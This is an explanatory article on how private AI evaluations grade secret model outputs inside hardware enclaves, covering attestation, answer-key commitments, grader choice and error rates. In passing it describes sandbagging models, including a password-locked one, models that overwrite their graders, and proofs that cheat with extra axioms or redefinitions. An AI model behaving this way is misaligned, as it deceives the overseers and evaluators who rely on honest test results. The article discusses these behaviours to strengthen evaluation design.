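# Grading secret model outputs against secret answers inside an enclave

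## The grading step when both sides keep secrets

A private evaluation is a test of an AI model in which the tester keeps its questions and answers secret and the model's owner keeps the model secret. Evaluators hide their questions because public ones spread across the web, where developers gather text to train new models, and the next model may then answer from memory. Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024), in *TRUCE*, proposed private testing as a remedy, and Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, point to strong evidence of leaked test questions in roughly half of 31 models. Owners protect a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, because they are very expensive to produce and anyone with a copy of them and the code that runs them has the model.

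The two parties can still run the test by using an enclave, an area of a processor whose memory the chip encrypts so that not even the machine's operator can read it. (Engineers also call this a trusted execution environment.) Each party sends its material to the enclave in encrypted form, the model takes the test inside, and only an agreed result comes out. Organizations tried this in pilots in 2024 and 2026. On recent hardware, the protection adds little time. When Rajore and colleagues ran the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 on a language test, each sample took 0.0535 seconds on a graphics chip in its confidential mode and 0.0530 seconds without the protection. The main cryptographic alternative is secure multi-party computation, in which the parties' own machines exchange scrambled messages without an enclave. It took 12.3 seconds per sample.

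Running the model is therefore the easier part. Someone or something must also mark the replies, and marking needs both secrets at once.

### One test, two secrets

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator holds 400 secret questions about a dangerous skill, with secret reference answers, and a rival holds a secret model. Under their signed agreement, a model that scores 60% or more (at least 240 right answers) counts as having the dangerous capability and faces restrictions, so its owner wants a low score. The agreement allows only the score to leave the enclave.

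When a model answers a question with two paragraphs, the grader needs both the reply and the reference answer to decide whether the reply describes the right method. A model owner who grades a 400-question test learns the whole answer key, while an evaluator who grades it sees 400 samples of what a rival's model can do.

Because the evaluator chooses the questions, it also chooses what those samples give away. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues on how states could check each other's compliance with AI agreements, gives a military example. A state could slip in questions that test whether the other side's model recognizes a particular camouflage pattern, and learn from the replies where the other side's forces are vulnerable.

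### What each party checks before it sends anything

The guarantee behind an enclave starts at the factory. The manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer then publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. On that foundation, the 400-question test could run as follows, in a sequence that combines the procedures of Trask and colleagues with those of Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*:

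1. One party starts an enclave with software that both have agreed on. Hosting the enclave gives that party one privilege, the power to switch it off.
2. As each layer of software loads, from the firmware up to the application, the system computes its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single bit. These hashes are the measurement.
3. The software inside the enclave creates a fresh pair of keys. The private key never leaves the enclave.
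4. The chip's signing key signs a report, the attestation. It contains the measurement, the new public key and a random number that the requesting party has just supplied. The random number proves that nobody is replaying an old report.
5. Each party, on its own, traces the signature back to the manufacturer's certificate, looks for its random number and compares the measurement with the value it expects.
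6. Only then does the owner encrypt its weights, and the evaluator its questions and answers, so that only the enclave can decrypt them.
7. The enclave runs the model and the grader. It releases the score with a further attestation that binds the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the test data.

The details of who signs the report vary between chip makers. On Intel's TDX, which seals a whole virtual machine, the processor attaches a cryptographic checksum to the report. A special Intel enclave then verifies the checksum and signs a version that outsiders can check, as Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) explain in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*. They also warn that the report describes only the software as it was at the start, so it would not show later tampering inside the enclave.

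A measurement is useful only to a party that knows which value to expect. For that, Trask and colleagues rely on reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the public source code gets a bit-for-bit identical file and hence the same hash. The model owner can compile the agreed software, including the grader, and check the resulting hash against the measurement. It can also leave this to someone it trusts, and a single honest rebuilder who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

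### Fixing the test in advance

Attestation ties the score to the files that entered the enclave on the day of the test, but it does not stop the evaluator from preparing a new answer key the night before. A commitment prevents this. Rajore and colleagues compare it to a locked box that hides its contents, cannot be altered once handed over, and can be opened later with a key. In the invented case, the evaluator would hand over a commitment to all 400 questions and answers on the day the parties sign, and the owner could do the same for its weights. On the day of the test, the evaluator gives the enclave the questions, the answers and the key to the box, and the program stops if the questions and answers do not match the commitment. An outside auditor who has already examined the secret answer key can then know that the test used the same one.

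A plain hash can commit a party to some secrets without revealing them. In the scheme of *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the enclave hashes the model's weights once at startup, fixes the private inputs before computing on them, and signs a statement that binds model, inputs and instructions to the output. The paper holds that hashes of private values reveal nothing about the values, which is a fair assumption for a file of weights but not for short answers. If the evaluator published the hash of a single multiple-choice answer, the model's owner could hash the letters A to D and find the match. Commitment schemes prevent this by mixing a long random number into the data.

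### The trust that remains

Only the chip maker can rebuild the lowest layers of the system, the processor's microcode and security firmware, because that code is closed. Trask and colleagues consider this tolerable because the parties already rely on the maker's signature, every customer's chip runs the same firmware, and a party can reject reports from firmware older than a version it chooses. A cloud operator and a chip maker would have to work together to cheat. But the whole system fails if the secrets inside the chips leak or the maker mishandles its certification keys.

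Schnabl and colleagues consider running the same test on hardware from several makers, so that each party can pick the attestation it trusts. This makes it harder to pass off a false result, but it also makes a leak easier, since one broken enclave is enough to expose the weights and the answer key.

The assumption is even weaker between rival states. Harack and colleagues advise treating any system that hasn't had years of intense scrutiny as vulnerable, and note that NVIDIA did not design the confidential mode of its Hopper chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. They suggest using a data center on neutral ground, with both sides monitoring the hardware. A grader inside the enclave has the same vulnerabilities, so it can't protect the answer key any better than the chip does.

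### The verdict as a separate program

Rajore and colleagues supply a compact notation for the score. The questions are x_1 to x_t, where t is the number of questions, and the reference answers are y_1 to y_t. M stands for the model's architecture and w for its weights, so M(w, x_i) is the model's output on question i. The verdict z_i is 1 if M(w, x_i) = y_i, and 0 otherwise. The score is the mean of the verdicts:

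score = (z_1 + z_2 + … + z_t) / t

In the invented case t is 400, and the model counts as dangerous once the verdicts add up to 240.

The equals sign suits a multiple-choice test, where the output "C" either matches the key or does not. Two paragraphs of prose will hardly ever match a reference answer letter for letter, so free-form replies need a more general verdict, z_i = G(M(w, x_i), y_i), where the grader G turns a reply and a reference answer into pass or fail. G may be a few lines of code, a second language model or a person. Rajore and colleagues allow for this by adding that the enclave can compute other functions of the outputs.

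G is separate from the model and from the answer key, and the details of how it grades can change the score a lot. Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 inside an enclave on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It scored 51.4%, or 57.4% when they excluded the replies that could not be parsed. Those figures imply that the grading program could not parse about one reply in ten. Suppose that the secret model gets 224 of the 400 questions right and gives 40 replies that G cannot parse. The model scores 56% and avoids the restrictions if G counts those replies as wrong, but it scores 62% and is restricted if G drops them.

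Both sides therefore have to accept G before the test. The evaluator may not want to show its grading program, because a rubric (a written list of marking criteria) or a test script gives away much of the answer. But the owner does not want an unknown program to handle its model's outputs, since the program could leak them.

Harack and colleagues favor open infrastructure with secret test content, which here would mean a public G and secret reference answers. That works as long as G contains no secrets. Publishing G also gives the owner time to study it, and an owner who wants a low score could train its model to phrase correct answers in ways that G marks wrong.

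When part of G must stay hidden, Trask and colleagues let a party black out portions of its code, as long as those portions call only functions from an approved list and none of those functions sends data out of the enclave. The enclave checks these conditions, and the code runs only after both parties approve.

*Attestable Audit* (2026) describes another approach, in which a developer compiles its secret program inside one attested enclave, the builder, and a second attested program, the auditor, examines the source code. The builder and the auditor each issue a certificate. The other party never reads the secret program, but checks the certificates and recomputes the measurements of the builder and the auditor, whose code or finished files are public.

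These methods can assure the owner that a hidden grader will not leak, but certifying that it marks fairly is harder. A grader with no network access can still apply a bad rubric, and an auditor program can only check properties that someone has managed to write down.

### What can leak, and how a score can be wrong

The grader handles three kinds of secret: the questions, the reference answers and the model's outputs. Outputs can expose the evaluator's secrets as well as the model owner's, because a reply often restates the question. The amount leaked depends on which results the parties allow out of the enclave. On a 400-question test, a total score has 401 possible values and carries less than 9 bits of information. A list of per-question verdicts carries up to 400 bits and shows the evaluator which tasks the model can do. A written explanation of a verdict may quote the reply or the reference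 answer. Even the total score can reveal too much if the evaluator fills the test with 400 versions of one question, or if it is allowed to swap a single question, run the test again and compare the two totals.

The score can also be wrong, in four ways:

- **Wrong verdict.** The grader marks a wrong answer right (a false pass) or a right answer wrong (a false fail). With a false passes and b false fails, the released score differs from the true one by (a − b)/400. Twelve of each cancel out. Twelve false passes alone turn 230 right answers into 242 and push the model over the line.
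- **Wrong key.** The reference answer itself is mistaken. A grader that follows it faithfully repeats the mistake for every model that takes the test.
- **Wrong program.** The enclave runs a different grader, or a different model, from the one the parties agreed on.
- **A result that changes on a rerun.** Language models usually pick their words partly at random. Schnabl and colleagues ran the same compressed model on three hardware setups and got 48.6%, 51.4% and 52.6% on MMLU, differences they put down to this randomness. A gap of four points is 16 questions out of 400.

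Attestation guards against running the wrong program. The other three errors can occur in a perfectly sealed enclave that runs exactly the agreed software, and the signature on the score will still be valid.

### Which way each party wants the score to move

Whether an error helps or hurts a party depends on what the test is for. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding tamper-proof verification hardware to AI chips. It notes that a developer might want to prove that its model has not exceeded some score on a capabilities test, or that it has exceeded some score on a safety test. An owner who wants to show that its model is safe, or good at its job, wants a high score and gains from every false pass. In the 400-question case the owner wants a low score, so each false pass brings it closer to the restrictions.

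A lenient grader can thus harm the party it seems to favor. Suppose the grader is a language model from the owner's company and tends to grade the owner's model generously. Rivals would complain about this on a quality test, but under the 60% agreement the complaint would come from the owner. The evaluator wrote the answer key, and if it competes with the owner, it would benefit from a generous rubric because it gains when the model crosses the 60% threshold.

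The owner can also manipulate the replies instead of the marks by training its model to underperform on tests, which is known as sandbagging. Harack and colleagues describe a model that shows its dangerous skills only when the user supplies a password, and they doubt that known testing methods would catch it. No grader can correct for this, because a grader marks only the replies it gets. Petrie and colleagues point out that keeping the questions secret protects against an owner who would train its model to fail specific test tasks. If the grader leaked the questions or the answer key, every later test would lose that protection.

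### Four views on who should grade

One view is that the evaluator should do the grading, since it wrote the questions and knows what a right answer looks like. Staff of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, an independent evaluation body, did so in the 2026 pilot. Another view is that a fixed program should grade, because both sides can inspect it beforehand and it applies the same rule to every reply. Others would put a judge model, a language model that grades replies, inside the enclave. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a similar approach for public grant applications, building on services that publish which model, software and instructions they have approved. A fourth view is that cleared human experts should grade. In the version that Harack and colleagues sketch, the experts would work in a controlled facility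 and pass out one bit per judgment, but they would still remember what they saw.

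## Letting the evaluator grade the answers itself

If the evaluator grades the answers, the enclave only has to run the model and encrypt its replies so that only the evaluator can read them. The evaluator's staff then grade the replies outside the enclave. Outside testing already works much like this. An evaluator usually queries a proprietary model through its owner's API, the online service that customers use, and grades the replies. But the owner receives the questions in plain text, so the evaluator has to rely on a contract and on the owner's promise not to keep logs. The owner could hand over the weights instead, but Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights in order to protect its questions. An enclave hides the questions from the owner while still letting the evaluator do the grading.

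The people who wrote a question usually know best how to grade the replies. They know which steps of a method matter, and they can recognize a correct answer that looks nothing like the reference. They may also notice problems the rubric doesn't cover, such as truncated replies, wording that the model misread, or a mistake in the answer key. A grader that may release only a total score can't report these problems.

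Grading outside the enclave also leaves less to negotiate. The rubric never enters the enclave, so the evaluator doesn't have to black out parts of it and the owner doesn't have to approve a program it can't fully read. Trask and colleagues name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, ahead of any slowdown from the encryption, so this saves significant work.

In July 2026, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, proposed that outsiders should assess how developers train their models. It argued that companies already share information of comparable value with financial auditors, chip factories and security firms, according to a summary in MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, a digest of AI policy news.

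### The 2024 trial with stand-ins

The first trial of the method across two organizations used a public model and public data instead of real secrets. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for computing on data its users cannot see, ran it in 2024 with staff of the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that GPT-2, an old open model, stood in for Anthropic's private models, and that five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for the institute's confidential questions. The enclave ran in Microsoft's cloud on an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100 graphics chip.

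A researcher from either organization could write the test code using mock versions of the model and the dataset, with the same format as the originals but invented content. The researcher then submitted the code with policies on how the enclave could use each side's files. Staff on both sides reviewed and signed the submission. The enclave ran the code, sent the results to the researcher who had started the job, and shut down.

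With everyone on one call, this took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files into the enclave, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

In the trial, the team only ran the model and did not test grading, because earlier work had covered the other parts of an evaluation. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which revealed no secrets about GPT-2 but would have with one of Anthropic's own models.

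### The August 2026 pilot

Two years later, Google DeepMind supplied a real proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Google had made it generally available in July 2025 and described it as the fastest and cheapest model in the 2.5 family, according to MINT. The evaluator was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, had launched it in January 2026.

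The pilot used questions from AILuminate, a safety test run by the industry consortium MLCommons. They came from MLCommons's reserve of prompts that no model has ever processed. The prompts are designed to elicit harmful material about weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Grading a reply means deciding whether it breaks written criteria, so there is no reference answer to compare it with.

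MLCommons' data providers, not AVERI, wrote the prompts under strict confidentiality terms, and the prompts did not circulate widely among the working groups that wrote the criteria. AVERI had representatives in those groups, however, so its staff had inside knowledge of the criteria.

The enclave was a virtual machine in Google's own cloud. Intel's TDX encrypted its main memory, and a single NVIDIA H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory ran the model. Google streamed the weights into the enclave at startup. The program serving the model communicated through a channel that connects only programs on the same machine.

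OpenMined's software, PySyft, handled the attestation and both parties' approval of the code. In Trask and colleagues' procedure, the parties also choose in advance whether one or both of them will receive the result.

In the general design, the enclave also grades the answers and sends the evaluator only aggregate figures. In the pilot, AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the model's outputs, and its staff graded them rather than the enclave.

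According to MINT's account of AVERI's pilot report, by Carly Tryens, AVERI alone decrypted and graded the run, then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. Nobody published a score. Trask and colleagues don't state how many prompts AVERI used, how many people marked each output or how often they agreed, so outsiders cannot judge how reliable the marking was.

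Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore's context. Google could not see the prompts or the responses in either run, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined doesn't explain how the Singapore institute marked the responses, and neither do Trask and colleagues or Google's announcement of the pilot, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026).

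"Double-blind" had a narrower meaning in the pilot than it has in medicine. It meant that Google could not see the prompts and AVERI could not see the weights. AVERI's staff knew whose model they were marking, whereas the doctor who assesses the patients in a double-blind drug trial does not know who received the drug.

### Google's place in the chain of trust

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot fell short of their design. They had wanted Google to run the model using only layers from open-source libraries, so that AVERI could read or check all of the code. Rebuilding Flash-Lite that way proved too large an engineering job, so AVERI knowingly accepted some proprietary code that it could neither inspect nor check against the list of approved functions.

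The enclave's operating system was also a problem because outsiders cannot independently confirm its measurements. Its source code is open, Google publishes the expected measurements, and outsiders have validated its build process. But each build takes private signing keys as an input, so an outsider who compiles the same source cannot reproduce the file.

Finally, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report, although Google was both the cloud operator, which an enclave is meant to shut out, and the owner of the model under test. If AVERI had suspected Google of reading its prompts, Google itself would have signed part of the evidence against that suspicion. The 2024 trial was stronger on this point because it used attestation services from NVIDIA and Microsoft, neither of which was a party to the test.

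More engineering could close all of these gaps. For example, using a different cloud would remove Google's services from the verification. But closing the gaps would help protect only the evaluator's secrets, not the owner's.

### What the evaluator learns from the replies

The pilot hid the weights from AVERI but showed it the outputs. In the 400-question case, the agreement allows only the score to leave the enclave, so an evaluator that wanted to grade the outputs itself would first have to persuade its rival to release all 400.

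The owner has good reason to refuse. In a test of a dangerous skill, a correct answer gives working instructions, and a model that crosses the 60% line has produced at least 240 such answers. The evaluator already holds the reference answers, but a reference answer may be a single line, while the model's reply may give every step, or a method that the evaluator's experts had not thought of. The evaluator therefore learns more from grading a more capable model. Rival states also face the risk, described by Harack and colleagues, that the evaluator chooses questions to find out what the other side's model can recognize.

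Replies can also reveal how a model works, especially if they include its chain of thought, the reasoning many models write out before they answer. Apollo's proposal would require evaluators to read such reasoning in bulk. MINT reports that Apollo treats this as a risk to the developer's intellectual property and would contain it by keeping the work on machines the developer controls and limiting how much data can leave them. Four hundred replies are probably too few to train a copy of the model, but they're enough to show a competitor which problems it solves and how it approaches them.

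Apollo also suggests a trial in which the evaluator supplies grading prompts and the developer does the scoring. The outputs would stay with the developer, but in the 400-question case the developer would learn how the evaluator grades answers and probably much of the answer key.

### What the owner has to take on trust

If the secret model gets 228 of the 400 questions right, the evaluator's staff can make it pass by accepting 12 of the 172 wrong replies, about one in fourteen. With free-form answers, they might do this without being dishonest, by reading vague replies generously.

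The model's owner cannot check the evaluator's grading. It has the weights but not the questions, so it cannot repeat the test. It can't ask for the replies either, because they often restate the questions. The attestation covers only what ran inside the enclave, and the grading took place outside. Google was in a similar position in August 2026, when it received a report on its own model's replies but could not read them.

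Google had some reason to trust the evaluator. According to MINT, Brundage wrote on X that AVERI took no compensation for the work. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, but it accepts free use of models from six companies, including Google DeepMind. Brundage worries that auditors who depend on money from the companies they audit will let standards slip, and he cites financial auditing as a warning. One rule he has suggested would let companies pay for an audit but not choose the auditor.

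Such rules protect the public from an auditor who is too lenient with the company. They do less to protect the model's owner in the 400-question case, where the evaluator is a competitor that gains if the model crosses the line. Apollo's comparison with financial auditors also fails here, because companies don't usually let competitors audit their books. The rivals could hire a neutral body such as AVERI to grade the answers. But that body would hold both the answer key and the outputs, so the parties would need some way to control what its staff took away, as they would with a panel of cleared experts.

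### Whether the pilot needed more

Google gave up little by letting AVERI read the outputs. Flash-Lite had been on general sale for a year, and any customer could collect thousands of its replies. The pilot was meant to keep the test questions away from Google, and AVERI's grading did not interfere with that. No restriction depended on the score, so neither side had much reason to dispute it. The pilot was also meant as a first step. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage, the institute's founder, had described the aim of its planned audit pilots as going "from 0 to 1 rather than 1 to 100".

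This is a convincing defense of the pilot but a weaker defense of the method in the settings where its backers recommend it. Isaac and colleagues expect double-blind testing to matter most for highly sensitive evaluations, such as those in cybersecurity or by government bodies. In such evaluations, a successful reply might be a working attack on real software, and the model might be unreleased or have had its safeguards removed for the test. No customer could get those replies, and the owner would lose something by showing them.

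The count will also matter more once an auditor's findings have legal consequences, because a developer that disagrees with them will want evidence beyond the auditor's word. According to MINT, an Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large frontier developers to commission independent compliance audits from 2028 and to publish summaries.

The software does not require this arrangement, since the parties decide what leaves the enclave and who receives it. AVERI could have had the answers graded inside and taken out only the totals, as in the general design. That would have required turning its staff's judgment into a grader that could run in the enclave and that Google would approve.

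## Grading by fixed rules

A short program with fixed rules is the easiest grader for the two sides to approve. It always returns the same verdict for the same reply and reference answer. Both sides can read it line by line and find its hash in the attestation. For most kinds of question, the code contains no secrets, so the two sides don't have to negotiate over redactions. The program also takes almost no memory away from the secret model, which matters when the enclave has only one GPU, as in the August 2026 pilot.

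A fixed program's verdict cannot depend on which company trained the model or on how confident a reply sounds, and no instruction hidden in a reply can change its rules. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic graders, cites work in which language models approved a reply containing only a colon. A program that looks for the letter C would fail that reply. If the parties later dispute the score, an auditor who is allowed to see the transcripts can rerun the program and get the same 400 verdicts. Proving cryptographically that a short program ran correctly also takes far less computation than proving it for a language model.

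The form of the answer determines what such a program can grade. The rules range from comparing single letters to checking every logical step of a mathematical proof.

### Letters and short strings

Multiple choice needs the simplest rule, but the program still has to find the letter in the reply. In the audit by Schnabl and colleagues, the prompt gave a question and four options, then an instruction in capitals to answer with only A, B, C or D. Most replies followed this format. The rest account for the gap between the audit's two scores, 51.4% with unreadable replies included and 57.4% with them excluded.

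Schnabl and colleagues also graded versions of the model compressed to different degrees. Accuracy fell most under the harshest compression, to two bits per weight, mainly because more replies were unreadable. A grader that counts those replies as wrong therefore measures both the model's knowledge and how well it follows the format.

Careful software can remove most of this problem. The program that runs the model can let it reason freely if needed, then restrict its final output to one of the four letters. The agreement could also void the test if more than a few percent of the replies are unreadable, removing the owner's incentive to train a model that ignores the format.

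When the answer is a name or a short phrase, the program cleans up both strings before comparing them, typically by deleting spaces and punctuation and changing capitals to lower case. If the reference answer is "Marie Curie", then "marie curie." passes but "Curie, Marie" fails.

Grades depend heavily on the details of the clean-up. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) rewrote reference answers in provably equivalent forms and ran several widely used math checkers on them. Depending on the checker, answers in a box, a common notation for marking the final result, passed 0% to 75.1% of the time, and answers in scientific notation passed 0% to 100% of the time. Two configurations of the same library disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs.

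According to the paper, every checker worked as its designers intended, but the designs differed and hardly anyone documents them. The paper recommends that researchers report the checker's name, version and settings. An enclave enforces this automatically because a different setting produces a different hash, though the hash does not show whether the setting was a good one.

### A checker for numbers and formulas

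An answer such as 1/2 has many correct forms, so graders for mathematics usually combine several comparisons. Here is a simplified checker of that kind:

```
same_answer(reply, key):

1. a = the text after the last "Answer:" in the reply
   if there is no such text, return FAIL

2. in both a and key, delete spaces, dollar signs and a final period,
   and change capitals to lower case

3. if a and key are identical, return PASS

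4. if a and key are both plain decimal numbers:
       if |a - key| <= 0.0001 * |key|, return PASS
       otherwise return FAIL

5. parse a and key as formulas
   if either one does not parse, return FAIL

6. if a - key simplifies to 0, return PASS
   otherwise return FAIL
```

Step 4 allows for rounding, and step 6 tests symbolic equality, which would also show that (x + 2)/7 and x/7 + 2/7 are the same formula. Suppose that the reference answer is 1/2 and that six replies all give the right value:

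| Reply | What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Answer: 1/2 | The strings match at step 3 | Pass |
| Answer: 0.5 | "1/2" is not a plain decimal, so step 4 does not apply. At step 6 the difference is 0 | Pass |
| Answer: 2/4 | At step 6 the difference is 0 | Pass |
| Answer: 50% | The parser has no rule for the percent sign, so step 5 fails | Fail |
| Answer: one half | Step 2 turns it into "onehalf", which the parser treats as the name of an unknown variable, so the difference is not 0 | Fail |
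| So it's 1/2 | Step 1 finds no "Answer:" | Fail |

The obvious repairs also produce errors. If the program deletes the percent sign, it compares 50 with 1/2 and still fails the reply. If it divides by 100 whenever it finds a percent sign, "50%" passes here but fails when the question asks for a percentage and the reference answer is 50. Some published checkers accept the reference answer, a hundredth of it, or a hundred times it. "50%" then passes, but so does 5,000 when the answer is 50, and a hundredfold error in a dose or concentration is serious.

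A fixed-rule grader needs a dictionary to convert number words to digits. ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils*, a checker adapted from the one that accompanies the Qwen2.5-Math models, imports a library for this. The library would help with "one half" only if it handles fractions as well as whole numbers.

The clean-up in step 2 can cause grading errors. For example, it turns the mixed number "1 1/2" into "11/2", which is then marked wrong if the reference answer is 3/2 and right if it is 11/2.

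The tolerance in step 4 has a similar flaw. It is one part in ten thousand, so 10,001 passes when the answer is 10,000. That is reasonable for a measured quantity, but for a count it is a false pass. Gupta and Joshi report that the audit in *Where the Verifier Fails* found a real checker that accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or larger.

The verdict can also depend on how the evaluator wrote the key. The reply 0.33333 passes if the key contains 0.33333, but if the key contains 1/3, the program goes on to step 6, finds a small difference and fails the reply. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports that Math-Verify, a popular open-source checker, could change the mathematical expression when it parsed a reference answer directly, so the team put each reference answer in a box first.

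An evaluator with a secret answer key can catch many of these errors without help from the owner. Before committing to the key, it can write five or six correct versions of each reference answer and a few wrong ones, then run the agreed checker on all of them.

Fixed rules can occasionally give different verdicts on the same reply. Simplifying an awkward formula can take very long, so checkers often stop after a time limit and return a fail. A slow machine may fail a reply that a fast one passes. Limiting computation steps instead of seconds would avoid this.

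### How many right answers the rules reject

The largest public correction of such errors came in February 2025, on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of openly available models. The leaderboard tested models on 1,324 of the hardest problems in a set of school and university mathematics, and each model had to end its reply with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." According to Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), the old grader missed correct answers at every stage. It failed to find them when a model used a different closing sentence, could not parse intervals, matrices or "100%", and did not accept 0.333333 for 1/3.

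Hugging Face, which runs the leaderboard, replaced the old grader with Math-Verify and regraded all 3,751 models. The new grader marked an average of 61 more problems correct per model, which raised the average score by 4.66 points. The gains were uneven enough to reshuffle the top 20. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled. Scores for DeepSeek models almost tripled because these models usually put their answers in boxes, and the old grader couldn't extract boxed answers.

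This weakens the claim that a program has no preferences. The old grader did not identify DeepSeek's models, but it penalized a habit they shared, which affected their scores much as a bias would. Two parties who read the code carefully might still miss this flaw, because it shows only when someone runs the code on a particular model's replies. The model's owner could run that test on its own with public questions, but an owner who wants a low score would have no reason to report the flaw.

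Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured the errors of rule-based checkers directly in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They had GPT-4o label 8,000 replies to math problems as right or wrong, then checked 1,000 of the labels, which closely matched human judgment. They then ran three popular rule-based checkers on replies from a strong reasoning model. More than 99% of the replies the checkers passed were right, but the checkers passed only 86% of the right replies on average, and 78% on the hardest of the four problem sets. On a set of general science questions, one checker passed only 47% of the right replies. The share of right replies passed also fell as the models became stronger.

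In the 400-question case, the restrictions apply once the checker records 240 right answers. If it passes 86% of right answers and no wrong ones, the model must answer 280 questions correctly to reach that threshold. At 78%, the model would need 308. At 47%, a model that answered every question correctly would score 188 and go unrestricted. A test whose author writes the questions with the checker in mind should do much better, but a 60% threshold means little until someone has measured the checker's accuracy.

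The main alternative to fixed rules is a trained verifier, a language model, often a small one, that developers train only to compare a reply with a reference answer. *General-Reasoner* (2025) compared the two methods on 50,000 replies that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. A rule-based checker built on Math-Verify accepted 22.2% of them, and a trained verifier accepted 78.7%. The rules did worst on lists and free text, but they also made mistakes on multiple choice when a model wrote out the option instead of giving its letter. Because the sample contained only replies that Gemini had accepted, the comparison doesn't measure how many wrong replies the trained verifier would accept.

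*xVerify* (2025) covers both kinds of error. In its tests, Math-Verify, which was built for mathematics, gave the right verdict on 87.7% of math replies but only 45.1% of multiple-choice replies. The smallest xVerify model, with half a billion parameters, beat every method in the comparison except GPT-4o, which reasoned step by step before judging. *CompassVerifier* (2025) reports accuracies between 84.1% and 95.1% for a 32-billion-parameter verifier, depending on the subject.

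Rules and language models also differ in the direction of their errors. On a set of 500 math problems, one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that a rule-based checker failed 10.4% of right answers and passed no wrong ones, while a language model failed 16.2% of right answers and passed 33.6% of wrong ones. If the secret model got 224 of the 400 questions right, or 56%, then at those error rates the rules would give it about 201 marks and the language model about 247. Only the language model's grade would put the secret model above the threshold for restrictions.

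An owner who wants a low score therefore has a reason to insist on fixed rules, and the evaluator has a reason to resist them. This would not hold for every pair of graders, because newer verifiers make fewer errors than the one in that comparison, and some err in the opposite direction.

Huang and colleagues had rules grade every reply and a language model recheck only the ones the rules failed. This raised the share of correct replies that passed by about three percentage points, and more than 98% of passes were still correct. Among the replies the rules failed, the best trained verifier recovered 86% of the correct ones, though about one in ten of its passes was wrong. In an enclave, this arrangement would limit the language model, the less predictable grader, to a minority of the replies. The parties could also ask for separate totals from the two stages if they accepted the extra information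 leaving the enclave.

### Running code and checking proofs

The grader uses unit tests to check programs that the model writes, running each program on chosen inputs and checking its outputs. This requires no comparison with a reference text. Two programs that share no code can both pass, so few correct programs fail because of style or notation. False passes are the greater danger, because a handful of tests can miss a mistake.

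When outputs are graded with unit tests, the software that runs the tests can be public, but the tests serve as the answer key and must stay secret. The owner's model writes code that runs in the same enclave as the tests. Gupta and Joshi describe models that learned during training to overwrite the program that graded them. An enclave keeps outsiders away from its memory but does not by itself separate two programs inside it, so the software must run the model's code in a compartment with no access to the tests, the verdicts or the network.

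Proof grading has gone furthest in using fixed rules. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small program called the kernel checks every logical step of a proof. A model can still cheat without breaking any logical rule. It could add the theorem itself as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof, or redefine "prime number" so that an unproved claim about primes becomes trivial to prove.

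Arnal, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *AutoformBench*, designed their grading against such tricks. Their test contains 341 tasks from 24 advanced sources, with theorem statements that human experts wrote in Lean and other experts reviewed. The grading works as follows:

1. The model works in a disposable copy of the task, with one frozen file that contains the statement and another that it may edit.
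2. When the model finishes, the grader opens a fresh, trusted copy of the task and transfers only the proof file and its helper files. It discards every other change.
3. A program called Comparator checks that the proof establishes exactly the original statement, that the fixed definitions keep their values and that the proof uses only axioms from a permitted list.
4. Lean's own kernel must accept the proof.
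5. A second kernel, Nanoda, which other programmers wrote independently, replays it.

The model also reports whether it succeeded, but its report does not affect the verdict. GPT-6 Astra solved 281 of the 341 tasks, while 59 were not solved by any of the nine models in the comparison.

Most of this design would carry over to other tests in an enclave. The trusted copy corresponds to the questions and answers that the evaluator committed to when the parties signed, and both sides can read a short list of permitted files or axioms. A second kernel protects against a bug in the first, and formulas could be graded the same way, by two independent checkers with a flag whenever they disagree.

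Strict proof graders still contain mistakes. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) tested its grader on a set of tricky submissions, including some with extra axioms, altered statements or names that hide other names. The grader wrongly rejected one legitimate kind of answer and failed to catch one kind of redefinition.

The same project compared each accepted proof with the reference proof that it had withheld from the model. Some were 99% to 100% identical, and the project confirmed that these came from improper access. A grader would pass such copies, since a copied proof is still valid. In an enclave that holds both the model and the answer key, keeping the model from reading the key therefore matters as much as the grading rules.

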